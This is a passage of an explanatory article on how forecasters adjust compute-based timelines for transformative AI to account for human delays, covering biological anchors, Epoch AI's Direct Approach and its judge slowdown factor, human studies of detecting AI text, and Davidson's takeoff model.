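# How forecasters set human-slowdown adjustments on compute-based AI timelines

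## What a compute-based forecast is and where people enter it

A compute-based forecast estimates when transformative AI (TAI) will arrive, based on the computing power developers will have to train it. TAI is AI whose wide use would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The forecaster estimates how much computation it would take to train TAI, projects how much developers will be able to afford each year, and finds the first year in which they can afford enough.

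Even with enough computing power, people still have to do the research that AI cannot do, check what AI systems produce and reorganise workplaces around them, all of which takes time. A human-slowdown adjustment is any change that a forecaster makes to a compute-based forecast because people are likely to delay the result. *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023), a paper from the research institute Epoch AI, uses the similar term "human slowdown factor" for how many times more text a human judge needs than an ideal judge to tell a model's writing from a person's. Raising that factor makes the forecast earlier, because a model needs less training to pass a slower judge. Calling it the "judge slowdown factor" would help avoid confusion with human-slowdown adjustments.

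### From computation to a date

Training a neural network takes an enormous number of additions and multiplications. Forecasters count these in FLOP (floating-point operations), and the total for one training run is its training compute. Google's language model PaLM, for example, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Forecasters express numbers this large in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten, so 2 OOMs are a factor of 100 and half an OOM is a factor of about 3.2. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. That is 0.7 OOMs a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months.

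Counting operations alone understates progress because algorithms and training data also improve. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a new method reaches a given capability with a tenth of the computation the old one needed, a 10²⁵ FLOP run with the new method counts as 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute, a gain of one OOM with no additional hardware. The rate of these gains is much less certain than the growth rate of training compute. In early 2026, Epoch AI's best guess was that efficiency was growing about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. The rate is hard to measure because companies often do not disclose their training compute and benchmarks saturate too quickly to show a long trend. Some of the measured gain may also come from methods that help more at larger scale, in which case software progress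 partly depends on compute growth.

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, writes the effective compute of the largest training run as a product:

effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the OOMs that developers gain each year from software, from cheaper chips and from bigger budgets simply add up. With steady growth, the waiting time is a distance divided by a speed:

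years = gap in OOMs ÷ OOMs gained per year

*What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a slide presentation of Davidson's framework, estimates that effective compute grew by about 1 order of magnitude (OOM) a year over the preceding decade, with about 0.5 OOMs from spending, 0.4 from algorithms and 0.1 from cheaper computation. At that pace, TAI would be six years away if it needed 6 OOMs more effective compute than the largest run so far.

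The answer depends on the assumed growth rate. Epoch AI's more recent figures, 0.7 OOMs a year for training compute and roughly 1 for software, shorten the time to close the same 6-OOM gap to three and a half years. Using the two ends of Epoch's interval for software gives a range of two and a half to six years. Growth also changes over time, because budgets and chip supply limit spending, while AI that helps with research may raise the other terms. Most forecasters therefore recalculate the three terms for each simulated year instead of dividing once, but the division is still a good check on their models.

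### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, set the pattern for later work. According to Epoch AI's guide to the report, Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms, and when a developer could afford that much. Nobody had trained such a model, so for the first question she looked to the human brain, the only existing proof that general intelligence is possible, and asked how much computation had gone into producing it.

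There is no single estimate of how much computation training would require, so Cotra used six, called anchors. The lowest counts the computation one brain performs between birth and age 32, which after corrections comes to about 10²⁸ FLOP. The highest counts the computation all nervous systems have performed over evolution, about 10⁴¹ FLOP. Another uses the size of the human genome as a guide to the size of the model, and gives 10³³ FLOP. The remaining three start from the brain's processing power and the way neural networks scale. They range from 10³² to 10³⁷ FLOP, depending on how long the model must work before anyone can judge the result. Cotra gave these three a combined weight of 65%, and kept 10% for the possibility that all six anchors were far too low.

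To estimate when training would become affordable, she projected that algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three years and that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years. She also projected that the largest training budgets would double every two years after 2025 until they reached 1% of the output of the world's largest economy.

Because the inputs are so uncertain, the forecast is a spread of dates, which forecasters describe in percentiles. The 10th percentile is the year by which they think there is a 10% chance that TAI has arrived, and the 50th percentile, or median, is the year by which that chance is 50%. Cotra's 10th percentile was 2031, her median was 2052 and her 90th percentile was after 2100. She rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting more precision than she had. A two-year human delay is small compared with a spread of some seventy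 years, but it matters much more to a forecaster who expects TAI within five years.

Forecasts have since moved in that direction. By 2022, Cotra had moved her median to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, attributes most of the report's error to a single input. Cotra expected effective compute to grow about 3.6 times a year, but it grew 10.7 times, mainly because algorithmic efficiency rose about 200% a year rather than the 30% she had assumed. These rates equal 0.56 and 1.03 OOMs a year, so closing a gap of 10 OOMs would take eighteen years at the rate she expected and less than ten at the actual rate. An error this large in one growth rate can outweigh years of allowance for human delay, which is a reason to read any such allowance alongside the forecast's growth rates.

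Cotra estimated when a developer might be able to obtain the computation needed for TAI. Having enough computation is not the same as having TAI, and she acknowledged that she could have assigned too much probability to early dates because of unforeseen bottlenecks such as regulation. Her calculation does not include the time people take to review experiments, approve products or retrain workforces.

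People do enter the forecast through the trend in algorithmic efficiency, which reflects what human researchers achieved at human speed. A forecaster who extends that trend in a straight line already assumes that researchers will continue at a similar pace, so subtracting more for slow researchers would count the same delay twice. But if the forecaster lets AI accelerate research, it matters how much of that acceleration people hold back. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* (2023) reports that Davidson's model reached full automation around 2040 with default settings, and in 2053 with the effects of partial automation switched off. Much of the argument over human bottlenecks is about how many of those thirteen years AI can save.

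### Three places where an adjustment can act

In a basic compute-based forecast, the forecaster calculates a number of years from a gap and a speed, and can allow for human delay in any of the three.

The gap grows if people demand more of AI before they rely on it. A law firm might let a system draft letters but have a lawyer read every one until the system makes errors as rarely as an experienced clerk. If TAI has to meet that standard, it must be more capable, which takes more effective compute. In the example above, an extra 2 OOMs turn six years into eight. In its framework, Epoch AI suggests a correction of the same size for a reason unrelated to people. The scaling data behind its estimate come from general internet text, and more complex material may be harder to learn. Both corrections change the forecast in the same way, so a forecaster has to state the reason for a higher requirement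 as well as its size.

Speed falls when human work holds up the research. A programmer who uses AI may write an experiment in an hour and then wait until the next day for a colleague to review it. If such delays cut progress from 1 OOM a year to 0.75, closing the 6-OOM gap again takes eight years.

The third option is to leave the gap and speed unchanged and add years at the end. A hospital may buy a diagnostic system that works on the day it arrives, then spend two years training staff and settling who is responsible for its mistakes. Six years again become eight. Forecasters often add these years by judgement, and often for several reasons at once. Epoch AI's May 2023 framework said that TAI would probably arrive within 15 years if no war, regulation or other large disruption delayed it, and gave an overall median of about 20 years after considering all potential delays. The difference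 can't be read as five years of human slowdown, because the longer figure also allows for errors in the model and "probably within 15 years" is not a median.

The three methods give the same result in the example only because of the numbers used. If effective compute grew by 2 OOMs a year instead of 1, the unadjusted wait would be three years. The higher requirement would then add one year, as would the same proportional loss of speed, but the hospital would still add two. Faster compute growth shortens the first two kinds of delay but not a fixed lag, so a forecaster who chooses where to put an adjustment is also assuming whether faster growth would shorten the delay. Forecasters also risk double counting. The time people spend checking AI output could plausibly be entered as a higher requirement or as slower research, but entering the same hours as both would count them twice.

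### Capability date and impact date

A forecast can estimate when sufficiently capable AI will exist or when that AI will have changed the economy. Which date it estimates depends on the definition of transformative AI (TAI), and forecasters sometimes conflate them. Epoch AI's description of its interactive forecasting model defines TAI as AI that would bring about a change comparable to the industrial revolution "if deployed widely". The model treats TAI as achieved once effective compute exceeds the requirement, so it estimates when the capability will exist. But the description presents the output as a forecast of when TAI "will be deployed", although the calculation contains no step for deployment.

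Epoch AI's compute-based framework instead defines transformative AI (TAI) by its impact. TAI arrives in the first year that gross world product exceeds 130% of its previous peak. Two alternative conditions, one about energy use and one about human survival, cover upheavals that output figures might miss. Under the economic test, the hospital's two years count in full.

Davidson's definition lies somewhere in between. He says AI can "readily" perform a task if organisations would profit from adapting their work to it and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. AI can therefore meet the milestone when up to a year of reorganisation is still needed, even if no organisation has started. For AI to readily *automate* the task, Davidson also requires enough computing power to run copies in place of everyone who does it now.

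This last condition separates human delay from a shortage of machines. In its 2023 framework, Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI chips could together perform at most about 10²² operations a second. At a median estimate of 10¹⁵ for one human brain, they could have run some 10 million human-equivalent workers, against a human labour force of around 3 billion. Even if perfect software had been released that year to organisations eager to use it, they would have had to wait for factories to make more chips, and a chip factory takes about three years to build. A human-slowdown adjustment should exclude that wait, although it falls between the capability date and the impact date. The adjustment should include the adoption lag, which Epoch AI expects to exceed a year for AI, even though such lags have shortened greatly over time.

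Slow review inside an AI laboratory pushes back both the capability date and the impact date, while slow retraining in hospitals pushes back only the impact date, unless it also reduces the money or feedback that developers need for further progress. A forecaster who expects capable AI in 2030 and another who expects an economic transformation in 2035 may therefore hold the same view of the technology and differ only in which date they forecast.

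## Epoch's Direct Approach: how slowly people recognise AI text

Epoch AI's Direct Approach bases its compute requirement on the measured behaviour of language models instead of on the brain. Barnett and Besiroglu asked how much computation it would take to train a model whose writing an expert could not tell from a human expert's. The answer depends partly on how observant the expert is, which the method represents with a judge slowdown factor. Changing this factor can move the forecast date by decades.

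### Indistinguishability as a test of competence

Like Alan Turing's imitation game, the method assumes that if nobody can distinguish a model's work from an expert's, the model must be at least as competent as the expert, because any defect would give a judge something to notice. The converse does not hold, since a Go program can play superbly and still be easy to recognise as a program. Developers may also find ways to automate research that take less computation than training a model to copy researchers. For both reasons, the method gives an upper bound on the computation required.

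Barnett and Besiroglu measure how close a model has come to a human expert by its k-performance, the average amount of output a judge must see before reliably telling the two apart. In their example, a chess program has a k-performance of 250 moves relative to a grandmaster. Most games end well before 250 moves, so a grandmaster would rarely recognise the program within one game, and the program probably plays about as well as a grandmaster.

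Epoch AI used the scientific paper as its yardstick for transformative AI, reasoning that AI able to produce real scientific work would probably be transformative. The average paper in 2014 was 8.4 pages long, or about 5,600 tokens (the words and pieces of words that language models read and write) at 500 words a page. Epoch's staff were unsure how many papers' worth of text a model should have to sustain, and an internal poll gave an 80% interval of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 21,000 tokens, or nearly four papers.

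### An ideal judge and a slower one

To turn k-performance into a quantity that scaling data can predict, Barnett and Besiroglu first imagine a perfect judge. Suppose this judge must decide whether a coin is fair or lands heads 60% of the time. Tails is 1.25 times as likely from the fair coin, so each tails multiplies the odds that the coin is fair by 1.25. Heads is 1.2 times as likely from the biased coin, so each heads divides those odds by 1.2. Equivalently, the judge can keep a running total, adding the logarithm of 1.25 for each tails and subtracting the logarithm of 1.2 for each heads. The judge stops when the odds for either coin reach an agreed level, such as 9 to 1, which is 90% confidence.

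If the coin is fair, the total moves towards the right answer by an average of 0.02 per toss. The judge needs a total of 2.2, the natural logarithm of 9, which takes roughly a hundred tosses. The average gain per observation is called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It measures how different two sources are, in nats if the logarithms are natural. It is zero for identical sources, which no amount of evidence could tell apart.

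Text works the same way if the judge knows how likely a human expert and the model each were to write every next token. Developers already track something close to the KL divergence when they train a language model. Training reduces the model's cross-entropy loss, which is its average surprise at the next token of human text. That loss has two parts:

cross-entropy loss = entropy of human text + KL divergence

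The entropy is the unpredictability of human writing, which no model can remove. The loss above the entropy measures how much evidence each token provides that a model wrote the text. A model that halves this excess loss can therefore write about twice as much before an ideal judge identifies it. Because each token depends on the ones before it, Barnett and Besiroglu also assume that the statistics of language stay the same throughout a text and that a long enough sample represents the whole.

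People fall short of this judge. Barnett and Besiroglu represent the shortfall by dividing every update by a constant, the judge slowdown factor:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + (log Bayes factor ÷ judge slowdown factor)

The Bayes factor is the ratio by which the evidence should change the odds. With a slowdown factor of 10, a token that should double the judge's odds raises them by only 7%, so the judge needs ten times as much text as an ideal judge.

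The same equation describes a judge who weighs evidence correctly but misses most of it. Someone comparing a painting with a generated image may look for misshapen details and ignore faint pixel patterns that would also show which image was generated. If such a judge notices a tenth of the evidence, the average gain per token is again a tenth of the ideal. Barnett and Besiroglu call this share the "attending fraction", and the slowdown factor is 1 divided by it.

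### From the factor to computing power

The link to training compute comes from the Chinchilla scaling law, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2022 after training more than 400 language models of different sizes. According to their law, excess loss is the sum of two terms. One shrinks as the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) rises to the power 0.34, and the other as the amount of training data rises to the power 0.28. When a developer splits a compute budget in the best way between parameters and data, total excess loss falls as compute to the power 0.154, which is 0.34 × 0.28 ÷ (0.34 + 0.28). Since k-performance is inversely proportional to excess loss,

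k-performance ∝ judge slowdown factor × compute^0.154

and, turned round,

compute required ∝ (k-performance required ÷ judge slowdown factor)^6.5

Only the ratio of the two polled quantities matters. Making the slowdown factor ten times smaller or the k-performance requirement ten times higher raises the compute requirement by 6.5 OOMs, or about three million times. This figure follows from the exponents Barnett and Besiroglu use, though they do not give it themselves. They describe the relationship between compute and k-performance as linear, but it is linear only on their graph, where both axes are logarithmic.

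*Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) uses the same formula to derive the rule that a hundred times more compute doubles the length of text a model can sustain. Liu put GPT-4's training compute at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which implies an excess loss of 0.14 nats per token. At that loss, an ideal judge would reach odds of 10 to 1 after about 17 tokens, and a judge with a slowdown factor of 10 would need about 170 tokens, or 150 words. A model would need two billion times GPT-4's compute to last through a 4,000-word paper. If GPT-4 cost $10 million to train, as Liu assumed, that model would cost 200 years of the world's economic output. Liu concluded that the first human-level AI would not be a scaled-up GPT.

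Epoch's staff thought a slowdown factor of about 53 was more likely than 10. Using 53 in Liu's calculation cuts the cost about 50,000-fold, to around $400 billion. Neither cost estimate accounts for better algorithms or cheaper chips. Scaling alone can therefore look either hopeless or just very expensive under this method, depending on how observant the judge is assumed to be.

### A value from a staff poll

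Nobody had measured the slowdown factor when Epoch AI built its model, so Epoch staff estimated it in an internal poll. Barnett and Besiroglu combined the individual answers using an arithmetic or a geometric mean, whichever they thought more appropriate. The distribution has a median of 53.1, a 15th percentile of 9.84 and an 85th percentile of 290. Epoch AI calls the factor perhaps the model's most subjective parameter.

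In *A proposed method for forecasting AI*, the blog post that introduced the method, Barnett suggested sanity-checking the slowdown factor by asking over what length of text the Chinchilla model reasons coherently. Someone who thinks it manages a tweet but not a short blog post would put the factor between 10 and 50. This kind of reasoning convinced Barnett that 10⁴⁰ FLOP was a reasonable hard upper bound for training TAI with 2022 algorithms, and he put his central estimate between 10³⁰ and 10³⁵. The check still relies on a guess, but one about the coherence of text, which people can inspect, rather than about judges.

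The poll's 80% interval for the factor runs from 6.6 to 433, a ratio of about 66. Raising that ratio to the power 6.5 gives a spread of nearly 12 OOMs in required compute. The interval for k-performance corresponds to a spread of about 13 OOMs. If the two are independent, together they give an 80% interval of roughly 18 OOMs, not counting uncertainty about the scaling law. Barnett and Besiroglu criticised Cotra's biological anchors for spreading the requirement over more than 20 OOMs, and their own first estimates are not much narrower. They argue that their method's advantage is that experiments could narrow the range.

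Epoch also proposed an experiment in which volunteers would reveal a text one word at a time by pressing a key, stopping when they were 90% sure whether a person or a model had written it. The organisers would let them practise and reward them for speed and for being correct about as often as they claimed. The slowdown factor would be the number of words people needed divided by the number an ideal judge would need. Repeating the test with different models would show whether the factor is constant.

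No one appears to have published a run of this experiment. One obstacle Liu identified is that an ideal judge must know how likely a person is to write any given piece of text. A phrase like "technically fork" may never occur in the reference texts, yet a person could write it. Liu suggested instead asking people to distinguish between two language models, or between one model at two randomness settings, because the exact probabilities are then available. Players would pay a little play money for each further character and bet when they felt sure enough.

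### How far the dates move

*Now THIS is forecasting*, a 2024 post by Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, reports what happened when the group changed the inputs to Epoch's interactive model. The middle column below is a separate calculation that uses the exponent of 6.5 and the logarithmic midpoint of each range.

| Input changed | Rise in required compute | Median date for TAI |
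|---|---|---|
| None (factor 6.6 to 433) | – | 2033 |
| Factor 5 to 100 | 2.5 OOMs | 2039 |
| k-performance ten times higher | 6.5 OOMs | 2057 |
| Factor 2 to 5 | 8 OOMs | 2076 |

The ranges for the factor are 10th to 90th percentiles. Convergence Analysis wrote of the last test that "greater increases" to the factor gave medians several decades later. But the range in that test, 2 to 5, is a large decrease, so the later medians came from lowering the factor. The mistake is easy to make because the parameter's name suggests delay.

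Each additional OOM adds more time than the one before. The first 2.5 OOMs add six years, about two and a half years each, while the last 1.5 add nineteen. Epoch's model caps both the share of world output that developers can spend on a training run and the total gain from better algorithms, so effective compute grows quickly at first and then more slowly. The narrower ranges also remove some of the very high factors that give early dates, so the shift in the midpoint explains only part of the difference.

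Changes in the other direction made much less difference, and the earliest median Convergence Analysis could produce was 2025. By default, the model takes into account that nobody had achieved TAI with training runs of up to about 10²⁵ FLOP, the largest at the time. It treats each year of training at a given scale as a chance for TAI to arrive, and lowers the probability of any requirement that would have made its arrival likely by then. Barnett and Besiroglu chose this over simply deleting every requirement below 10²⁵ FLOP because a forecaster who has seen 10²⁵ FLOP fall far short should also doubt 10²⁶. The model therefore cannot move much probability into the past, however slow the judge is. Since the model was built in 2023, a median of 2033 can move only about ten years earlier.

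Epoch AI's own page gives a median of 2029, with a 57% chance of TAI by 2030. It does not explain the difference from 2033, but it lists two revisions that could account for it. In July 2023, to adjust for the Direct Approach giving an upper bound, Epoch scaled every requirement's logarithmic distance from 10²⁵ FLOP by five-sevenths. A requirement of 10³⁴ becomes about 10³¹·⁴, which brings it two to three years closer if effective compute grows by 1 OOM a year. In October 2023, Epoch also raised its estimates of how fast investment and algorithms improve. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, which ran the model with inputs from a forecasting tournament, gives Epoch's earlier default median as 2036.

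### What studies of human judges suggest

The closest thing to a measurement of the slowdown factor is Liu's rough estimate from "Human or Not?", a 2023 online game in which players chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a person or a bot. Liu estimated that each side wrote 30 to 50 tokens and that players guessed correctly 60 to 70% of the time, which implies that they gained 0.01 to 0.03 nats of evidence per token. An ideal judge should have gained 0.14 nats per token from GPT-4, so the estimated factor is between 5 and 14.

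That range lies in roughly the bottom fifth of Epoch's distribution. Based on the Convergence Analysis tests, it would put the median date between 2039 and 2076. But the game used several models, and Liu had a usable compute estimate only for GPT-4. Players could also ask questions, which the theory does not account for.

A more recent study, *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026), set out to separate the information in a text from what a judge extracts. More than 3,800 people read short stories about deception, irony or misunderstanding, each followed by one human and one AI answer to a question about the story, and had to say which answer was which. The researchers scored them using d′ ("d-prime"), where 0 means guessing. With GPT-4's answers, people scored 1.36 when asked to find the AI's answer and 1.10 when asked to find the human's. With GPT-5's answers, they scored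 0.77 and 0.27.

GPT-5's answers were still distinguishable from human ones. GPT-5 as a judge had a d′ of about 2.0 to 2.1, and a simple statistical classifier using features such as typing errors, punctuation and redundancy identified 92.5% of pairs correctly. Under standard assumptions, the evidence a judge extracts is proportional to the square of d′, so GPT-5 extracted between 7 and 55 times as much from each pair as people did. Zhao and colleagues did not calculate this ratio, and the uncertainty in the human scores alone widens the range to between about 4 and 800. GPT-5 is also not an ideal judge, so its advantage over people is at best a rough lower limit on the slowdown factor. That limit is consistent with Epoch's median of 53, but also with much higher values.

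People differ greatly in how well they recognise AI text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, hired people to read 300 English non-fiction articles, half of them written by AI. Four readers who rarely used language models for writing did little better than chance: they labelled 57% of the AI articles as AI-written, but also about 52% of the human ones. Five readers who often used such models for writing caught 93% of the AI articles in the same test and mislabelled only about 4% of the human ones. The majority vote of these five was wrong on only one of the 300 articles. Russell and colleagues gave them no training or feedback.

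Barnett and Besiroglu imagine a trained expert as the judge, with tools and time if necessary, so those five readers are a closer match than a member of the public. The five were already more than 90% accurate on articles of under 1,000 words, or about 1,300 tokens. The AI articles in that test came from GPT-4o. If they differed from human writing as much as Liu's formula estimates GPT-4's writing does, an ideal judge would need about 17 tokens, and the slowdown factor for these readers would be below about 80. That would rule out the upper part of Epoch's range for skilled judges and make the forecast later.

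The factor could exceed the limit of 80, however, because an ideal judge would spot chatbot text sooner than the formula implies. Developers tune chatbots on human feedback after the training that the scaling law describes, which gives them habits that a pure imitator of human text would lack. Russell's experts relied on such habits to recognise AI text, including favourite words such as "crucial" and vaguely optimistic conclusions. This mismatch between tuned chatbots and the scaling law affects every attempt to calculate the factor from studies of commercial chatbots.

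Other recent studies mostly find that people are bad at recognising AI text. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) collected 2,318 judgments of news articles from 1,054 people, who could not reliably distinguish human writing from the output of any of six language models, including small ones. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, reports similar results among professionals. Spine surgeons could not tell whether a person or an AI had written applicants' personal statements, and 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones. Several of the reviewed studies had fewer than ten judges.

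Results from conversation tests are more mixed. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), each judge talked with a person and a model at once for five minutes. Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, compared with 21% for GPT-4o, the baseline. But *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) followed Turing's original instructions more closely, and only one participant misidentified the language model. Prompts and test rules can evidently change the outcome while a model's training compute stays the same, and the Direct Approach has no term for either.

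### Is one constant enough?

Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, found the overall approach elegant and recommended publication, but was irritated by the assumption that judges always update too slowly by the same factor. He objected that such judges could notice this, estimate the factor and correct for it. For example, a judge who knows that ten tokens' worth of evidence moves them only as far as one token's worth should can multiply their updates by ten.

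This objection does not apply to the attending-fraction version, because judges who know that they miss nine-tenths of the evidence still cannot recover it. The two versions predict the same average amount of text, but judges could remove the limit in the other version by thinking about it.

Sempere suggested that people may also have an error rate, sometimes reading evidence as pointing the wrong way. A slowdown factor can still capture the average effect of small error rates. If a judge misreads 40% of equally strong pieces of evidence, the correct 60% outweigh them by a fifth of the total, which has the same average effect as a factor of 5. At 50% the judge makes no progress, and above 50% more text makes the judge more confident of the wrong answer. No slowdown factor can describe a judge with an error rate above 50%, because a factor can slow an update but not reverse it.

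Three studies have found such judges. Jones and Bergen's participants identified GPT-4.5, rather than the real person, as the human almost three times out of four. When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to pick out the human answers, it did worse than chance because it associated longer answers with people, but the AI usually wrote the longer ones. Russell's inexperienced readers took any unusual vocabulary as a sign of AI and were nearly as confident as the experts.

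Even for judges who do better than chance, the factor may vary with the model and the length of the text. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the accuracy of Zhao and colleagues' classifier fell from 98.3% to 92.5%. By a conversion like the one above, the classifier's evidence fell by about half and people's by at least two-thirds. That comparison covers only two models, but if people keep falling further behind the classifier, the factor will rise as models improve and the Direct Approach's date will be too late. Loth and colleagues found that accuracy fell after about 30 judgments as people tired, so a judge reading several papers may also need more text than a constant factor implies. But judges can get much better with practice, as Russell's experts had, which would make the date too early.

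Sempere also worried that a model's output might be almost perfect except for an occasional obvious mistake, like the malformed hands in some AI images. The judge would then jump from doubt to near certainty in one step, whereas Barnett and Besiroglu assume that the judge stops close to the chosen threshold. Sempere did not expect this to introduce much error, and he thought the assumptions were reasonable approximations overall.

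### What an undetected model can do

Raising the slowdown factor lowers the compute requirement, but it also weakens the reason for believing that the requirement is enough. The test is whether a judge can distinguish the model's text from human text. Because an ideal judge would use every flaw, a model that fools one must be competent. A slow judge may miss flaws that matter, so fooling one is weaker evidence of competence.

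Many of the clues that an ideal judge would use have nothing to do with competence, which supports Barnett and Besiroglu's slowdown adjustment. For example, GPT-5's answers had denser punctuation and fewer typing errors than human ones, and a scientist could overlook both differences without misjudging the science. A judge who ignored only irrelevant clues would be right to take longer. However, the slowdown factor is a single number, so it does not distinguish between missing a stray comma and missing a false step in a proof.

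Some readers of *A proposed method for forecasting AI* also doubted that papers were the right test. One objected that an important new paper goes beyond everything written before it, so a model that matches the statistics of existing papers may only repeat what people already know. Barnett replied that he was trying to measure how hard it is to train a model to think reliably over long sequences, and that models such as GPT-3.5 could already produce original work like poetry. Another questioned whether a paper's length was the right standard, since an equation describing nature can be very short but take a long chain of thought to find. If k-performance should reflect the work behind a paper and not just its text, the required k-performance could be far higher, and each tenfold increase adds 6.5 OOMs of training compute.

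Another objection was that science requires experiments as well as text. Barnett agreed. He explained that his forecast was about models that reason as well as people over long stretches. He had assumed that such models would lead to a transformed economy, but he had not defended that assumption and found it questionable himself. He also thought the Direct Approach would most likely prove useless for forecasting TAI, though still better than the forecasting models that existed then.

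### The scaling law underneath

The calculation extends the Chinchilla law many orders of magnitude beyond the models used to fit it. Sempere noted that a formula with so many adjustable parameters can easily fit past data, and he expected most of the uncertainty to come from whether the trend continues. The data also came from general internet text. A reader of Barnett's post asked whether a model's average loss might keep falling because it was learning more about other subjects, even if it got no better at science. Barnett answered that he would use scaling data for scientific work if he had any.

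Critics also questioned the law's floor, the loss that remains with unlimited parameters and data. The method treats this floor as the entropy of human writing, but one commenter argued that it is only the limit for a particular kind of model and training. Barnett replied that the two should be the same for a sufficiently flexible model, but conceded that limits such as how much text a model can consider at once might make them differ. Liu compared estimates of the entropy of English and found that most were around 0.8 bits per character, while the Chinchilla law gives 0.54. Liu thought much of the gap might depend on how well the way text is split into tokens suits the data. The gap still matters because k-performance is long only when a model's loss is very close to the floor, so a small error in the floor can be a large share of the difference between them.

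In April 2024, Epoch researchers reported that the published scaling law did not fit DeepMind's own data, which they had reconstructed from a graph because they had no access to the original measurements. DeepMind had trained Chinchilla on about 20 tokens of data per parameter, but the published law implied that about 70 would have been best for a model of that size. Epoch's refitted law was consistent with the ratio of 20 that DeepMind used.

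Convergence Analysis put both versions of the law into Epoch's Python notebook, which uses somewhat different assumptions from the interactive model and gives later dates. The refit moved the median date for TAI from 2054 to 2044 and reduced the median compute requirement from about 10³⁶ to 10³⁴ FLOP. The probability of TAI by 2030 rose from 10% to 19%. Convergence Analysis warned against reading 2044 as an updated Epoch forecast, but the refit would probably make Epoch's own forecast earlier too.

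The refit also makes the forecast less sensitive to the judge's slowdown factor. It raises the data exponent from 0.28 to 0.37 and the parameter exponent from 0.34 to 0.35, so k-performance grows as compute to the power 0.18 instead of 0.154. Reducing the slowdown factor tenfold therefore raises the compute requirement by about 5.6 orders of magnitude, compared with 6.5 under the original law.

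## Davidson's takeoff model: unautomated tasks and a correction made by eye

Tom Davidson's 2023 Full Takeoff Model treats people as workers, whereas in the Direct Approach they only judge what AI produces. Until AI can do every task in AI research, people must do the rest, and their pace limits overall progress. According to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, Davidson combined Cotra's biological anchors with economists' models of automation. He uses Cotra's work to estimate the effective compute that full automation requires, and the economists' models to estimate how much research and the economy speed up once AI does part of the work.

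In his Open Philanthropy report, Davidson mainly asks how long AI will take to go from readily automating 20% of cognitive tasks to readily automating all of them. He calls this interval takeoff, and weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. His best guess is that, with 2020 algorithms, 20% automation needs 10³² FLOP and full automation needs 10³⁶, a gap of four orders of magnitude. In his model, crossing that gap takes about 5 years with AI's help, compared with about 12 without it. The time AI can save depends partly on the human bottleneck, the work that only people can do so far.

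### The speed-up from partial automation

Suppose AI takes over a share x of all tasks and people move to the others. If x is 50%, the same workforce can put twice as much time into each remaining task. If AI at least matches what people used to produce on the automated tasks, total output doubles. In general, output rises by a factor of at least

1 ÷ (1 − x)

Organisations can run many copies of an AI system, so AI will soon produce far more on its tasks than people did. How much this helps depends on whether extra output on some tasks can make up for scarce output on others. A laboratory with unlimited AI programmers could test every idea its researchers have, including weak ones, but it would still have to wait for the researchers to think of them. Davidson represents this with the substitution parameter, ρ. If AI does an unlimited amount of work on the automated tasks, output rises by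 a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − x)^(1 + 1/−ρ)

Davidson's best guess for ρ is −0.5, which makes the exponent 3. With half of all tasks automated, the maximum speedup is 1 ÷ 0.5³, or 8. Automation therefore speeds up the work by a factor of 2 to 8, depending on how much AI labour organisations use.

The exponent comes from a standard economics formula that raises the output of each task to the power ρ, averages the results and raises the average to the power 1/ρ. When ρ is negative, a huge output raised to that power is close to zero and adds almost nothing to the average, so only the human tasks still count. In the example, people produce twice as much on each human task, which gives a factor of 2. Halving the number of tasks that count gives another factor of 4, for a total of 8.

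The more negative ρ is, the tighter the bottleneck. The table applies the formula to several values of ρ, including Davidson's.

| ρ | Maximum with 20% automated | With 50% automated | With 75% automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 3.1x | 32x | 1,024x |
| −0.5 (Davidson) | 2.0x | 8x | 64x |
| −1 | 1.6x | 4x | 16x |
| −2 | 1.4x | 2.8x | 8x |
| No substitution | 1.25x | 2x | 4x |

With no substitution, extra AI labour on automated tasks adds nothing, so the maximum equals the minimum. The evaluation group METR assumes this in a later model. The choice of ρ makes little difference when AI does a fifth of the work, but when AI does three-quarters of it, the highest figure in the table is 256 times the lowest.

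The same formula applies to research, but it gives only the immediate gain. Discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easier ones, so the formula overstates the pace of research when the gap between partial and full automation is wide. Davidson's full model accounts for this and also includes tasks that neither people nor AI can do, such as running experiments, which need equipment or computing power. A shortage of computing power for experiments, like a shortage of chips, is not a human delay, because it can slow software research even after AI has replaced every researcher.

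In the longer *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson works through a simplified version of the model without tight bottlenecks. In this version, the growing number of human researchers contributes more to the growth of research effort than AI does until AI has automated about 25% of research tasks. He suggests in a note that about 35% may be more realistic.

### How much is known about ρ

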